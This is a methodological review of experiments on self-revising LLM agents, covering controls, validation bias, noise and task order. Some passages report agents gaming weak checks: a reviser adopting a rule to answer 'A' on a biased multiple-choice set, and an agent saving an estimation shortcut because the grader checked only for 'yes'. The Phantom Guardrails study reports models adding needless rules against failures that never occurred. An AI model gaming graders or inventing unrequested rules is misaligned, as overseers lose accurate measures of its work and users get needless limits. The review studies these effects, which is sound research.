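The system is a language model with frozen weights and a small add-on of 12,288 adjustable numbers. The model assigns probabilities to four short programs, one of which is correct. A separate program runs all four on four examples and reports each one's error rate. The add-on then adjusts itself twice to favour the programs with fewer errors. In the sham arm, the experimenters shuffle the four error rates among the programs before each adjustment. In the reset arm, they undo the adjustments before the test.

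| Arm | Error on new inputs (%) |
|---|---:|
| Real feedback | 29.3 |
| Reset | 54.0 |
| Sham feedback | 57.7 |

Real feedback beats sham feedback by 28.4 points. Compared with the reset arm, real feedback raises the score by 24.7 points and sham feedback lowers it by 3.7. Without the reset arm, the experimenters would have overestimated the benefit of real feedback. The sham feedback also carries some information, because a random shuffle of four numbers leaves one of them in its original place on average.

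The model couldn't use the same feedback when it had to read it in the prompt. With the error rates written there and no adjustment, its error was 61.8%, higher than with no feedback. The feedback did contain enough information to choose well, because a simple rule that picks the program with the fewest errors on the examples had an error of only 0.8%. The model was small, with about a billion parameters, and a larger one might well have managed. Still, a failure to improve from written feedback doesn't prove that the feedback was poor.

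In a second study, Zou and Donz had the system predict the outcomes of automated software checks in two open-source projects. The add-on kept adjusting as results came in. The average prediction loss (lower is better) was 0.127 with no adjustments, 0.181 with real feedback and 0.331 with shuffled feedback. The system clearly responded to the content of the feedback, but it predicted better with no adjustments. If the study had compared only real and shuffled feedback, adjusting would have appeared to help a lot.

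### Lessons that hardly seem to matter

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, applied several of these controls to agents with written lessons. They tested ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, a shared memory for teams of agents, using 13 base models and nine benchmarks.

The study distinguishes raw experience, such as transcripts of past attempts, from condensed experience, meaning lessons drawn from them. The researchers blanked out the transcripts, scrambled the order of their steps or replaced them with transcripts from unrelated tasks. They blanked out the lessons, damaged them or replaced them with strings of symbols or irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion". They also removed each section, including its heading.

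Altering the transcripts usually lowered the score a lot, while altering the lessons usually made little difference. A G-Memory team running on Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of its simulated household tasks. It completed 47.8% when irrelevant transcripts replaced the curated ones, and 77.6% when symbols replaced the lessons.

In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, even removing the lessons had only a marginal effect, perhaps because the agents could still read the transcripts. ReasoningBank is more interesting because it gives the agent only lessons. Removing them lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's success rate on all four groups of website tasks. But damaging them, or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols, changed the success rate very little and sometimes raised it slightly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the lessons help but the agent doesn't rely on their content. Some of the benefit may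 come from the presence of a block of text or from its format.

An agent may not use the lessons from its feedback for three reasons: many are too vague to guide an action, the model gives more weight to the current attempt than to its memory, and some tasks need no experience because the model already knows enough.

### What an unchanged score can hide

These results don't show that the agents failed to read their lessons. In the published example of a damaged lesson, error markers replace a few words, but the advice is still easy to follow. The advice is to look up an exact name when search results conflict, to avoid confusing people with similar names. An agent that read the damaged version carefully could do just as well as with the original.

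The average score can also stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes, for example if a lesson helps with ten tasks and causes ten other failures. Zhao and colleagues looked at website tasks that the agent completed without lessons but failed with them. Their percentages for Gemini-2.5-Flash imply at least 31 such cases among 187 shopping tasks, although some of these would have occurred by chance. In one case, the agent had to find the refund due on a cancelled order. It followed a lesson against opening an order's details when the total is already visible, so it skipped the details page and wrongly reported $2,126.32. Without lessons, the agent opened the page and found the correct amount, $365.42.

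Noise also makes these comparisons hard to interpret. With ExpeL and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score on a set of factual questions was 53% with the original lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. The test had 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and a real loss of several points could easily go unnoticed. Chance error in a baseline also affects every comparison made with it. On another question set, Qwen3-32B scored 48% with its original experience and lower under all seven alterations, while Qwen3-14B scored 37% with its original experience and higher under six of the seven. It seems unlikely that experience helps one of these models and hurts the other, so the first baseline may have been a little high by chance and the second a little low.

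*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) is a good example of how to report an inconclusive result. It compared a language model's revisions with random edits on 36 sets of laboratory measurements and found no detectable gain (p = 0.55). An equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a margin fixed in advance, was also not significant (p = 0.17). The experiment therefore showed neither that the revisions beat random edits nor that the two were equally good.

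Zhao and colleagues also measured how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the model's output, by calculating how sensitive the output was to small changes in that part. The lessons had little influence. But the calculation covers only the prompt just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had led the agent to the right page at the start, its effect would already be in the record of the current attempt, and the calculation would attribute it to that record.

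Other evidence suggests that content can matter a lot. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) gave an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-Next three versions of its instructions for the same 30 office and phone tasks. It completed 23% with no added instructions, 40% with useful ones and 20% with incorrect ones on the same topics. The useful and incorrect instructions took the same form, so the presence of added text can't explain the gap between their results. However, that gap is only six tasks. Another model had also written the instructions in advance, so the experiment tests whether an agent uses good advice, not whether it can get such advice from feedback.

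A more sensitive test would use lessons that recommend different actions and record which action the agent takes. For the invoice agent, one lesson could recommend opening the last page first and another the second page first. Even if both lessons led to the same success rate, the page the agent opened first would show whether it had used the lesson.

### Lessons written from bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) uses a test of this kind to find out what happens when feedback depends partly on chance. A good decision can fail through bad luck, and if the agent then writes a lesson against that decision, it may make a worse choice next time.

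The experiment used 256 synthetic worlds, each with a routine task and two tools for doing it. A log of past runs showed that one tool was more reliable, with a success rate of 80–93% compared with 50–70% for the other. For each world and each of 11 models, the test had three steps:

1. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter decided whether it succeeded or failed.
2. The model read the record of that run and wrote a lesson, using ReasoningBank's instructions with small changes.
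3. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

The memory item could be the lesson from that run, a swapped lesson written as if the run had ended the other way, an irrelevant fact, or a bare command to use the worse tool. Everything else stayed the same.

One more failure should hardly affect the choice of a model that has the log. In a sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, or 84.2%. Another failure would lower this to 83.8%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%.

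After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they read the lesson written from that failure. The rate was 0.4% when they read an irrelevant fact instead, and also 0.4% when they read a lesson written from a success. The failure lesson added no evidence to the log and report of the previous run, so its wording must have changed the choice. The wording had this effect only when the previous run was reported as a failure. When the models read the same lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

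Some of these choices were not clear errors. Half of the logs included a note that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points with that note and 18.1 points without it. Without the note, a recent failure might mean that the tool had just broken, so switching could be a reasonable precaution.

Lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time when given the lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant fact. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures, and only the failure instructions ask the model to work out why the attempt failed. This encourages the model to find a fault even where there was none.

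Nakayashiki tested two changes to the instructions. One added a note asking the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. The other used the same instructions for successes and failures, and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often, in percent, the models chose the worse tool after a chance failure, for the six models with the clearest effects and for all 11 together.

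| Base model | Original lesson | With added note | With single instructions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| All 11 models | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

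Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, whether they had read a lesson or an irrelevant fact. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they write lessons or how they read them.

The single instructions worked better overall, but neither change helped Mistral Large 4. Both changes also carry a risk that the experiment couldn't measure, because every failure in it happened by chance. A writer that learned nothing from failures would therefore have done perfectly. In real use, some failures mean that a tool has broken, and an agent that attributes every failure to chance would keep using that tool.

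Simpler tests would have missed much of this. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 obeyed the bare command to use the worse tool in only 0 and 4 of 1,024 cases, respectively. A test that planted only such commands might have suggested that these models don't act on their memory, yet their own lessons clearly influenced them. Searching the lessons for the worse tool's name would also have been misleading. The name appeared in 67% of Opus 5.5's lessons from failures, but the model never acted on it. It appeared in none of Grok 4.7's, even though that model was influenced by its lessons.

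The lesson both gives advice and mentions the failure a second time, and either could have influenced the choice. Separating the two would take a further control, a memory item that records the failure without giving advice. The experiment also tested only a single lesson read once, with a choice between two tools and a reliable log at hand. It doesn't show how often real agents are misled in this way, or whether the effect grows as lessons accumulate.

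### Rules for failures that never happened

A reviser can also invent a failure where there was none. For example, the invoice agent might file twenty invoices, two of them for the same amount, and have none rejected. A reviser told to fix the agent's mistakes could decide that those two were duplicates and add a rule against duplicates.

*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this in a simple board game. A model read the records of several games and chose which automatic checks to add to the player. One option was a check that blocked violations of an unnamed "special rule". In most of the tests, no such violation could occur and every move was labelled legal.

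The test covered five models, with 60 runs per condition. The models added the check in all 60 runs when the records contained a real violation, and in none when the games were legal and unremarkable. When some of the legal games happened to include a repeated move to the same square, they added it in 15 of 60 runs. In their explanations, they cited the repeated moves as violations, probably because many real board games restrict repetition. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases and two models for none, so the 25% rate is weak evidence about models in general.

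The experimenters then changed one condition at a time, and each change eliminated the invented failures:

- Other patterns, such as moves along a diagonal, which don't resemble a familiar rule, produced none in 180 runs.
- One added sentence stating that the list of rules was complete reduced the count from 15 to 0.
- Neutral instructions, which no longer described the games as failures to fix, also reduced it to 0.

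Neutral instructions did not always keep out the unnecessary check when the model revised repeatedly. The researchers ran a four-round loop that accepted any change that didn't lower the score, and the model could add checks but never remove them. By the end, 11 of 60 runs had acquired the unnecessary check. It never changed the outcome of a game, so no one could detect it from the scores. Many validation gates work similarly. For instance, the gate in Liu and colleagues' study of agent skills accepted new rules unless the validation score fell.

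Requiring evidence solved the problem in this game. When each new check had to come with a real failure that it would have prevented, the loop accepted none of the unnecessary checks and still adopted the useful ones in all 60 runs. This was easy to enforce because a program could verify every violation. An invoice system could use its rejection messages as evidence in the same way, but an agent that gets only a profit or loss has no list of failures to cite.

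A run of flawless attempts is a useful extra control. If the reviser writes as many new rules after twenty accepted invoices as after twenty rejected ones, the feedback probably has little influence on its rules.

### Errors that outlive a rule

An unnecessary check may do no harm, but a wrong rule can affect the records the reviser uses to write later rules. Suppose the invoice agent adopts a rule to enter the delivery date as the invoice date. It files fifty invoices that way, and the accounting system accepts them because it doesn't check the date. If an operator then deletes the rule, the reviser may write it again the next time it reads those fifty accepted filings.

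In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. To address it, they keep the transcripts and outcomes of past attempts but discard written guidance after a single use. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar past attempts and either reads them directly or has a model write fresh advice from them. They compared this with a version that stored the advice for later tasks. The table gives success rates on held-out tasks, averaged over three runs.

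| Base model | Tasks | Advice discarded (%) | Advice stored (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | Online shop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Storing the advice lowered the score in all four cases. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that transcripts help agents more than lessons do. An agent can therefore learn from feedback without keeping written rules, so poor results from stored rules don't show that the feedback was useless.

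The comparison doesn't establish that errors led to more errors, because stored advice could do harm in other ways, such as taking up space in the prompt or suiting only the task it was written for. The direct evidence that errors led to more errors is weaker. The researchers flagged a stored rule as harmful if tasks on which the agent had retrieved it succeeded less often than other tasks. New rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from attempts made using a flagged rule. But hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the rules were harmless, because the agent would retrieve the same rules for them and fail anyway.

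Checking the rules before storing them gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule, an agent that relied on stored rules improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on the online shop. But adding the screened rules to the agent that normally discards its advice lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. These figures have no uncertainty estimates, but they suggest that a rule can pass a sensible review and still make an agent worse.

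Experimenters could plant an error to test directly whether the reviser reproduces it after it is deleted. They could give one invoice agent a wrong rule about dates and another the correct rule, let both work for a while, and then delete the rule from each. If the reviser wrote the wrong rule again more often for the first agent, the error must have survived in the records of that agent's attempts.

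## On which tasks should the two agents be scored?

Experimenters can measure how much a self-revising agent helps while it works by grading it on each new task before it learns from that task. To test whether its rules have become better, they should freeze the rules and use held-out tasks. Scores can rise without any reusable improvement if the agent is graded on tasks it has practised, on retries of its failures, or on the tasks used to select its rules.

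### Online scoring and frozen testing

The protocol described earlier uses online scoring when it scores each batch before the reviser reads the results, and frozen testing when it tests a copy of the current rules on held-out invoices.

The two procedures can give different figures for the same agent. Suppose the static agent files 80% of invoices correctly in each of four equally hard batches, while the self-revising agent files 80%, 84%, 88% and 90%. Its average lead online is

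(0 + 4 + 8 + 10) ÷ 4 = 5.5 points

The company gained 5.5 points while the agent was learning. If the rules from the last batch were frozen and tested, they would show a lead of about 10 points, which is what the company can expect from them on similar invoices.

Online scoring needs no separate test set and suits tasks that can't be repeated. *Live-Evo* (2026), for example, describes a memory system for agents that predict future events, where the agent has to keep adapting during the test. But online scoring tests each version of the rules on different tasks, so one hard batch can make a good revision look bad. Frozen testing gives every version the same tasks, but it doesn't measure how well the agent adapts during the test.

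Held-out tasks can be very similar to the practice tasks or quite different from them. Lin and colleagues use both kinds in their trading benchmark. The similar tasks have new market data, and the different ones also change the opponents or how the agent sees the market. One method they tested, SkillOpt, edits a document of rules and keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. It scored 0.76 above the static agent on the similar tasks but 0.27 below it on the different ones. Another method, SkillBoost, beat the static agent on both, by 1.60 and 0.54 respectively.

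### Why practised tasks are a poor test

The invoice agent could learn to look for purchase order numbers on the second page, or it could note that a particular invoice has the number 4471. Both lessons help if the experimenters retest it on the same invoice, but only the first helps with a new one. A rising score on practised tasks can therefore come from reusable rules, remembered answers or both. SEAR's sealed judge avoided this problem by grading each final program from starting states that the agent had never seen.

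*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with text games whose rules the agent has to discover. In one condition, the agent plays the same game in every episode. In the other, the characters, objects or layout change but the hidden rules don't. In the game Poisoner, for example, the agent chooses dishes for a king and learns his tastes from which dishes he accepts. If the menu is fixed, the agent only has to remember the position of a good dish, but if the menu changes each time, it has to know why the king liked the dish.

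The table shows how fast seven models improved over ten episodes, in points per episode, on a scale where 100 is each game's reference score. All the models ran in the same agent program.

| Base model | Same game repeated | Game changed each episode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
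| GPT-5.6-SOL | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the games repeated but second slowest when they changed. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slowest on repeated games and fastest on changed ones. The gap between the columns reflects more than remembered answers, because a changed game also requires the agent to recognise where a known rule applies. Each slope comes from only three runs per game.

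The games also address the problem that a model may already know the rules of a familiar task from its original training. Li and colleagues invented rules that the models were unlikely to have seen. In an office game, for example, players improve their chances of promotion by taking a co-worker's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. With Opus 5, an agent that kept nothing between episodes averaged 36.6 points and did slightly worse in later episodes than in early ones. An agent that could reread its past episodes averaged 48.2, and one that wrote Reflexion-style lessons averaged 48.8.

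The Kimi K3 results on these games also show why a static agent is a better reference than an agent's own early scores. An agent that reread its past episodes and an agent using EvoTest, which revises its prompt after each episode, both averaged 48.0 points, while the static agent, which had no memory, averaged 31.9. Yet between the early and late episodes, the rereading agent gained 16.9 points and the EvoTest agent only 1.8. The EvoTest agent may have learned most of what it needed from the first episode, or its added components may have helped from the start. Comparing first-episode scores, before either agent had any experience, would help distinguish these explanations.

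Games with invented rules make it easier to show that an agent has learned something, but they probably exaggerate how much learning helps in ordinary work. The static agent can't fall back on general knowledge in these games, whereas it would often already know how to do ordinary tasks such as filing an invoice.

### Correct answers without evidence

An agent can answer a new question correctly without having learned the answer from experience. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) required agents to support their answers with evidence from their own play. The agents explored the video game Outer Wilds, in which the world resets after about 22 minutes and only the player's knowledge carries over. After each of eight rounds, each agent answered 164 questions about the game and cited the recorded video frames from which it had learned each answer. Two language models then judged whether each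 answer was correct and whether the frames supported it.

For the agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, the results were:

| | After round 1 | After round 8 | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 24 | 44 | 20 |
| Correct and supported, GPT-6.1 Sol as judge | 18 | 26 | 8 |
| Correct and supported, Gemini 4 Argon as judge | 19 | 30 | 11 |

The share of correct answers rose from 14.6% to 26.8%, but only 59% to 68% of the final correct answers had support. Supported answers account for 8 or 11 of the 20-answer gain, depending on the judge.

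The model may have known some of the other answers from training, since the game came out in 2019. But some answers may have been judged unsupported for a different reason: the judges had no reference pictures, so they could reject a frame that showed the right character without a name. A supported answer might also have come from training, with the agent finding the evidence afterwards. Asking the model all 164 questions before it played would have given a useful baseline. Yu and Tian also ran each condition only once, and they didn't give the question test to the agent without a knowledge base, so the experiment can't show how much the agent's written records contributed.

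### Retrying only the failures

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and it passes about 50. If the experimenters let it revise its rules and then retry only the tasks it failed, it will pass about 25 of them even if the revision does nothing. The agent will seem to have fixed half of its failures and raised its score from 50% to 75%. If it had also retried the 50 or so tasks it had passed, it would have failed about 25 of them, and its second score would again have been about 50%.

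This is regression to the mean. When a group is chosen for its unusually bad results, some of those results were due to bad luck, so the group tends to do better next time. The static agent would gain the same 25 tasks from a second try. To account for this, experimenters can retest both agents on all the tasks, or at least give the static agent the same retries.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Phantom Gains*, a study of models that train on their own output. They tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems. The second test seemed to show that it had learned to solve 6 problems and forgotten how to solve 9. They then gave the untrained model 128 attempts at each of a set of harder problems, and it never solved 25 of them. In another 128 attempts at each, it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once. A study that didn't retest the untrained model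 could have counted those 7 as new abilities.

Verdicts can still change between runs when the temperature is set to zero. Xu and colleagues used this setting in the first test, and the verdict changed on 16 of the 200 problems when the comparison was repeated. Sending the requests one at a time, rather than many at once, reduced this to 4.

Counting only losses misleads in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues tested agents on the same tasks before and after they learned something unrelated. The static agent's score fell in 23.6% of cases, although it had no rules to forget. SkillOpt's score fell in 20.8% of cases, but its average loss was larger (1.45 versus 0.93). Without the static agent for comparison, all of SkillOpt's losses might have looked like forgetting.

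*DecompGym* (2026) shows how a control changes what we can conclude from successful retries. Its agents design algorithms that split large optimisation problems into smaller ones. They succeeded in 117 of 176 retries (66%) when they read a diagnosis of each failure before trying again, and in 110 of 281 (39%) when they simply started again. At the lower rate, about 69 of the 176 retries would have succeeded without the diagnosis. This estimate is rough because the two groups contain different mixtures of easy and hard tasks.

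Comparing all the tasks at the same number of attempts avoids that difficulty. Agents given a diagnosis solved 963 combinations of model and task within three attempts, while agents starting fresh each time needed ten attempts to reach the same total. This is good evidence that the extra information helped, although the agents given a diagnosis also received their previous program, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

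When a model revises every answer, not just the wrong ones, much of the apparent benefit of revision can disappear. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), most models gained almost nothing or lost a little from a second pass over two sets of questions with objective answers. The strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, gained 0.6% on one set and lost 3.0% on the other.

### Choosing the best of five rule sets

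A validation gate can make rules look better than they are. Suppose a reviser writes five sets of rules that are equally good, and each validation score has a standard error of 3 points. Some sets will score too high by luck and others too low. The highest of five independent scores lies, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the true value:

1.16 × 3 ≈ 3.5 points

The winner's validation score is therefore about 3.5 points too high. If the experimenters compare it with the static agent's score, which they didn't select for being high, they will find a false improvement of 3.5 points. On new tasks, the winner will do no better than the other four.

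If the sets differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of their true quality and e the standard error of each score. With independent errors, the average exaggeration for the best of five is

1.16 × e² ÷ √(s² + e²)

When s and e are both 3 points, the winner scores about 4.9 points above the average set, but half of that lead is luck. Selection was still worthwhile in this case, though the winner's score overstates the benefit.

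Validation scores can be far too high when the validation set is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying text and solving mathematics problems. In each round, a model wrote four versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. Every round used the same validation tasks. With 16 of these tasks, the final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

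The gap between reported gains and held-out gains was also large when the model started from good instructions. In four runs on each of two classification tasks with 16 validation tasks, the program reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one classification task and did not change on the other.

As a remedy, Hu and Tang also tested scoring the initial and current instructions on 64 tasks that had not been used for selection. This removed the average exaggeration and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to detect small gains, which would require several hundred tasks.

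The same validation gain can mean different things depending on how many candidates were compared. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested two revising methods on mathematics problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and both gained 6.0 points in validation. The paper also simulated candidates with no real advantage and recorded the best result each time, to see what luck alone could produce.

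| Method | Candidates checked | Validation tasks | Validation gain | Typical gain by luck | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SkillOpt | 20 | 50 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA | 3 | 100 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

SkillOpt's gain was about what luck would produce, and it almost disappeared on the held-out tasks. GEPA's gain exceeded 95% of the simulated results, and most of it remained on the held-out tasks. The scores aren't fully comparable, because GEPA's score also includes some credit for format and completed calls. The simulation treats candidates as independent, although revisers usually build each one on earlier results.

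Experimenters can bring the bias back by using the final test to look for a better candidate. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best prompt in each run's archive appeared to beat the one the method returned by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers chose the best prompt on one half of the test data and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, the difference was −0.001.

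A stricter gate accepts fewer bad revisions but may also reject good ones. Shawn (2026) found in *PACE* that small models accepted 13 to 21 useless changes per run under the rule "keep it if the score went up", even when no real improvement was available. A gate that required stronger evidence accepted almost none. But in Hu and Tang's main study, stricter gates did not produce better final instructions than the simple rule. Lin and colleagues found that added safeguards halved the share of harmful revisions, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from 0 to 16.5%. Validation agreed with the held-out results only 56% to 57% of the time with or without the safeguards, so the safeguards mainly reduced the number of changes accepted.

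### Using the same validation tasks again and again

A longer run gives the agent more chances to find rules that suit only the validation tasks. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop and which rules to keep.

The method compares the proposed rules with the current ones on every validation task. A newly solved task counts as +1, a newly failed one as −1 and an unchanged result as 0. The method then places imaginary bets that the average gain per round is below one percentage point. The stake grows when the results are worse than that and shrinks when they are better. The run stops once the stake reaches 20 times its initial value.

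Early improvements could use up the stake and hide a later stall, so the program starts a new bet in every round. When the run stops, the program finds the bet that has grown most and takes the round in which it started as an estimate of when useful improvement ended. It then returns the rules from just before that round.

The table shows the results with SkillOpt and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The last three columns give accuracy on unseen tasks, in percent.

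| Benchmark | Stopped at round | Tokens saved (%) | Initial rules | Rules from full run | Rules after early stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SearchQA | 4 of 40 | 91.6 | 77.21 | 82.00 | 82.43 |
| GSM8K | 4 of 40 | 89.8 | 84.00 | 98.20 | 97.40 |
| OfficeQA | 8 of 16 | 48.4 | 14.53 | 33.72 | 32.56 |

Early stopping saved much of the computation without a clear loss of accuracy. The OfficeQA result is less certain, because its test had only 172 tasks and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 6.4. On a fourth benchmark, SpreadsheetBench, validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, and the method correctly did not stop the run.

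A full run on LiveMath, a multiple-choice test, went badly wrong when SkillOpt accepted a rule in round 16 to answer "A" without any reasoning. The rule raised the score because "A" was correct unusually often. The stopping method would have ended the run at round 8 and returned the rules from round 1. It would have stopped because earlier revisions had brought little improvement, not because it detected the bad rule. If the reviser had found the same rule in round 2, the method would have counted it as a large gain.

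Yin and colleagues prove that the method runs for at least 20 rounds on average before a false alarm, provided that worthwhile gains on the validation tasks continue. That is only half of a 40-round run. Because the gains are measured on the validation tasks, experimenters still need held-out tasks to find out whether the rules work on other tasks.

### When the task changes midway

Suppose the tax authority changes an invoice requirement, and two self-revising agents both drop to 50% accuracy. One returns to 90% after 10 invoices and the other after 80. If they are tested only after 100 invoices under the new requirement, they get the same score, but over those 100 invoices the first agent files 86 correctly and the second files 58.

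Lin and colleagues test this kind of adaptation with trading tasks whose rules reverse. An agent learns from three episodes in which one relation holds in the market, then from two in which that relation has changed. They freeze the agent's rules before the two changed episodes, after the first and after the second, and test all three versions on the same hidden episode from the changed market. The table shows how much each agent's score improved from the first test, minus the static agent's change.

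| Method | After one new episode | After two |
|---|---:|---:|
| SkillBoost | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| SkillOpt | −0.58 | 0.41 |
| Memory of lessons from single episodes | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Reflection | −0.24 | −0.33 |

SkillBoost and SkillOpt finished with similar gains, but SkillBoost improved at once and then lost more than half of its gain, while SkillOpt first got worse and then recovered. A final score alone wouldn't show either pattern. But none of these effects was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so they don't show which method adapts best.

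These figures also depend on how well the agent had learned the old rule. An agent that followed it closely might do very badly just after the reversal, then improve a lot merely by abandoning it. Reporting each agent's score at every test, alongside the improvement, would reveal this.

Keeping up with a changing task is different from getting better at a fixed one. If the static agent falls from 80% to 60% after a change while the self-revising agent stays at 80%, the self-revising agent is 20 points ahead but no better than it was before. Experimenters can show improvement at a fixed task only if later rules score higher than earlier ones on the same held-out tasks. To test whether an agent keeps up, they need to score both agents on new tasks from after each change.

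Testing an agent on later data with its rules frozen, as in SHARP's two-month trading test, measures whether the old rules still work but not how quickly the agent would have revised them. Results from only one kind of change also can't support a general claim. *AgentStream* (2026) tested five revising methods with three base models on varied sequences of tasks. The methods' reliability differed between sequences, and no method was best throughout.

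## How many runs are needed, and in what task order?

Experimenters should repeat the whole run, starting from R0 each time and using a new task order where the work allows it. A few runs per arm can reveal a large effect, but detecting a gain of one or two points often takes ten or more runs, and sometimes dozens.

### Why 812 tasks can be a single observation

Even a static agent's score varies from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. On one task, two runs of an agent began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in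 the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and fixed the problem.

An accident during one task affects only that task for a static agent, but a self-revising agent can write it into its rules. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to check whether a university in Pittsburgh was within an hour's drive of the airport. The map website failed to show a route, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance from the coordinates and added about 30%. The grader only looked for the word "yes", which was correct, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. Chance determined whether the agent saved this lesson at all. The earlier it did, the more often it used the method on later map tasks instead of the website's route planner.

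The later tasks in such a run are not independent tests of the revising procedure, because they all depend on the same chance event. A run over 812 tasks therefore produces 812 scores but only one example of what the reviser does from a fresh start.

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng and colleagues separate two sources of variation. Let σ be the standard deviation between repeated tests of one fixed set of rules, and let τ be the standard deviation in true quality between the rules that different runs produce. If experimenters make N runs and test each run's final rules m times, the variance of the average score is

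τ²/N + σ²/(N × m)

Testing the same rules more often reduces only the second term. If σ and τ are both 3 points, testing one run's rules 100 times gives a standard error of 3.0 points, while testing the rules from each of ten runs once gives 1.3. A company that only wants to know whether one finished set of rules beats R0 can ignore τ and test those rules many times.

Across 1,030 runs on four benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues found that σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and τ from 0 to 12.3. All runs start with the same rules, so τ is zero at first. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, τ grew to between 2.0 and 4.9 points by the last round. This growth is partly due to selection by noisy scores, because each run keeps a different set of revisions that scored well by chance.

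### Three runs each on three web benchmarks

Ye and colleagues retested two methods that had done well in previous studies, ReasoningBank (described earlier) and Agent Workflow Memory. Agent Workflow Memory writes short step-by-step procedures from successful attempts only and puts all of them in the prompt. The agents worked through three benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a map and the code-hosting service GitLab), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). The base model was GPT-5-mini, and the reviser saw the true verdict on every task. Ye and colleagues ran each method three times and a static agent three times.

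ReasoningBank raised the success rate slightly, by 1.5 points on WebArena (from 54.8% to 56.3%), 0.7 on VisualWebArena and 1.4 on SCUBA. Agent Workflow Memory lowered it slightly on all three. A t-test on the run scores gave p = 0.23 for ReasoningBank's gain on WebArena, so a method with no effect would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. With three more runs per arm, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, which suggests a small real gain but does not establish one.

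The overall figure also combines gains on some types of task with a loss on another. In the first three runs, ReasoningBank gained 7.0 points on the shopping tasks and 5.4 on the GitLab tasks but lost 4.6 on the map tasks.

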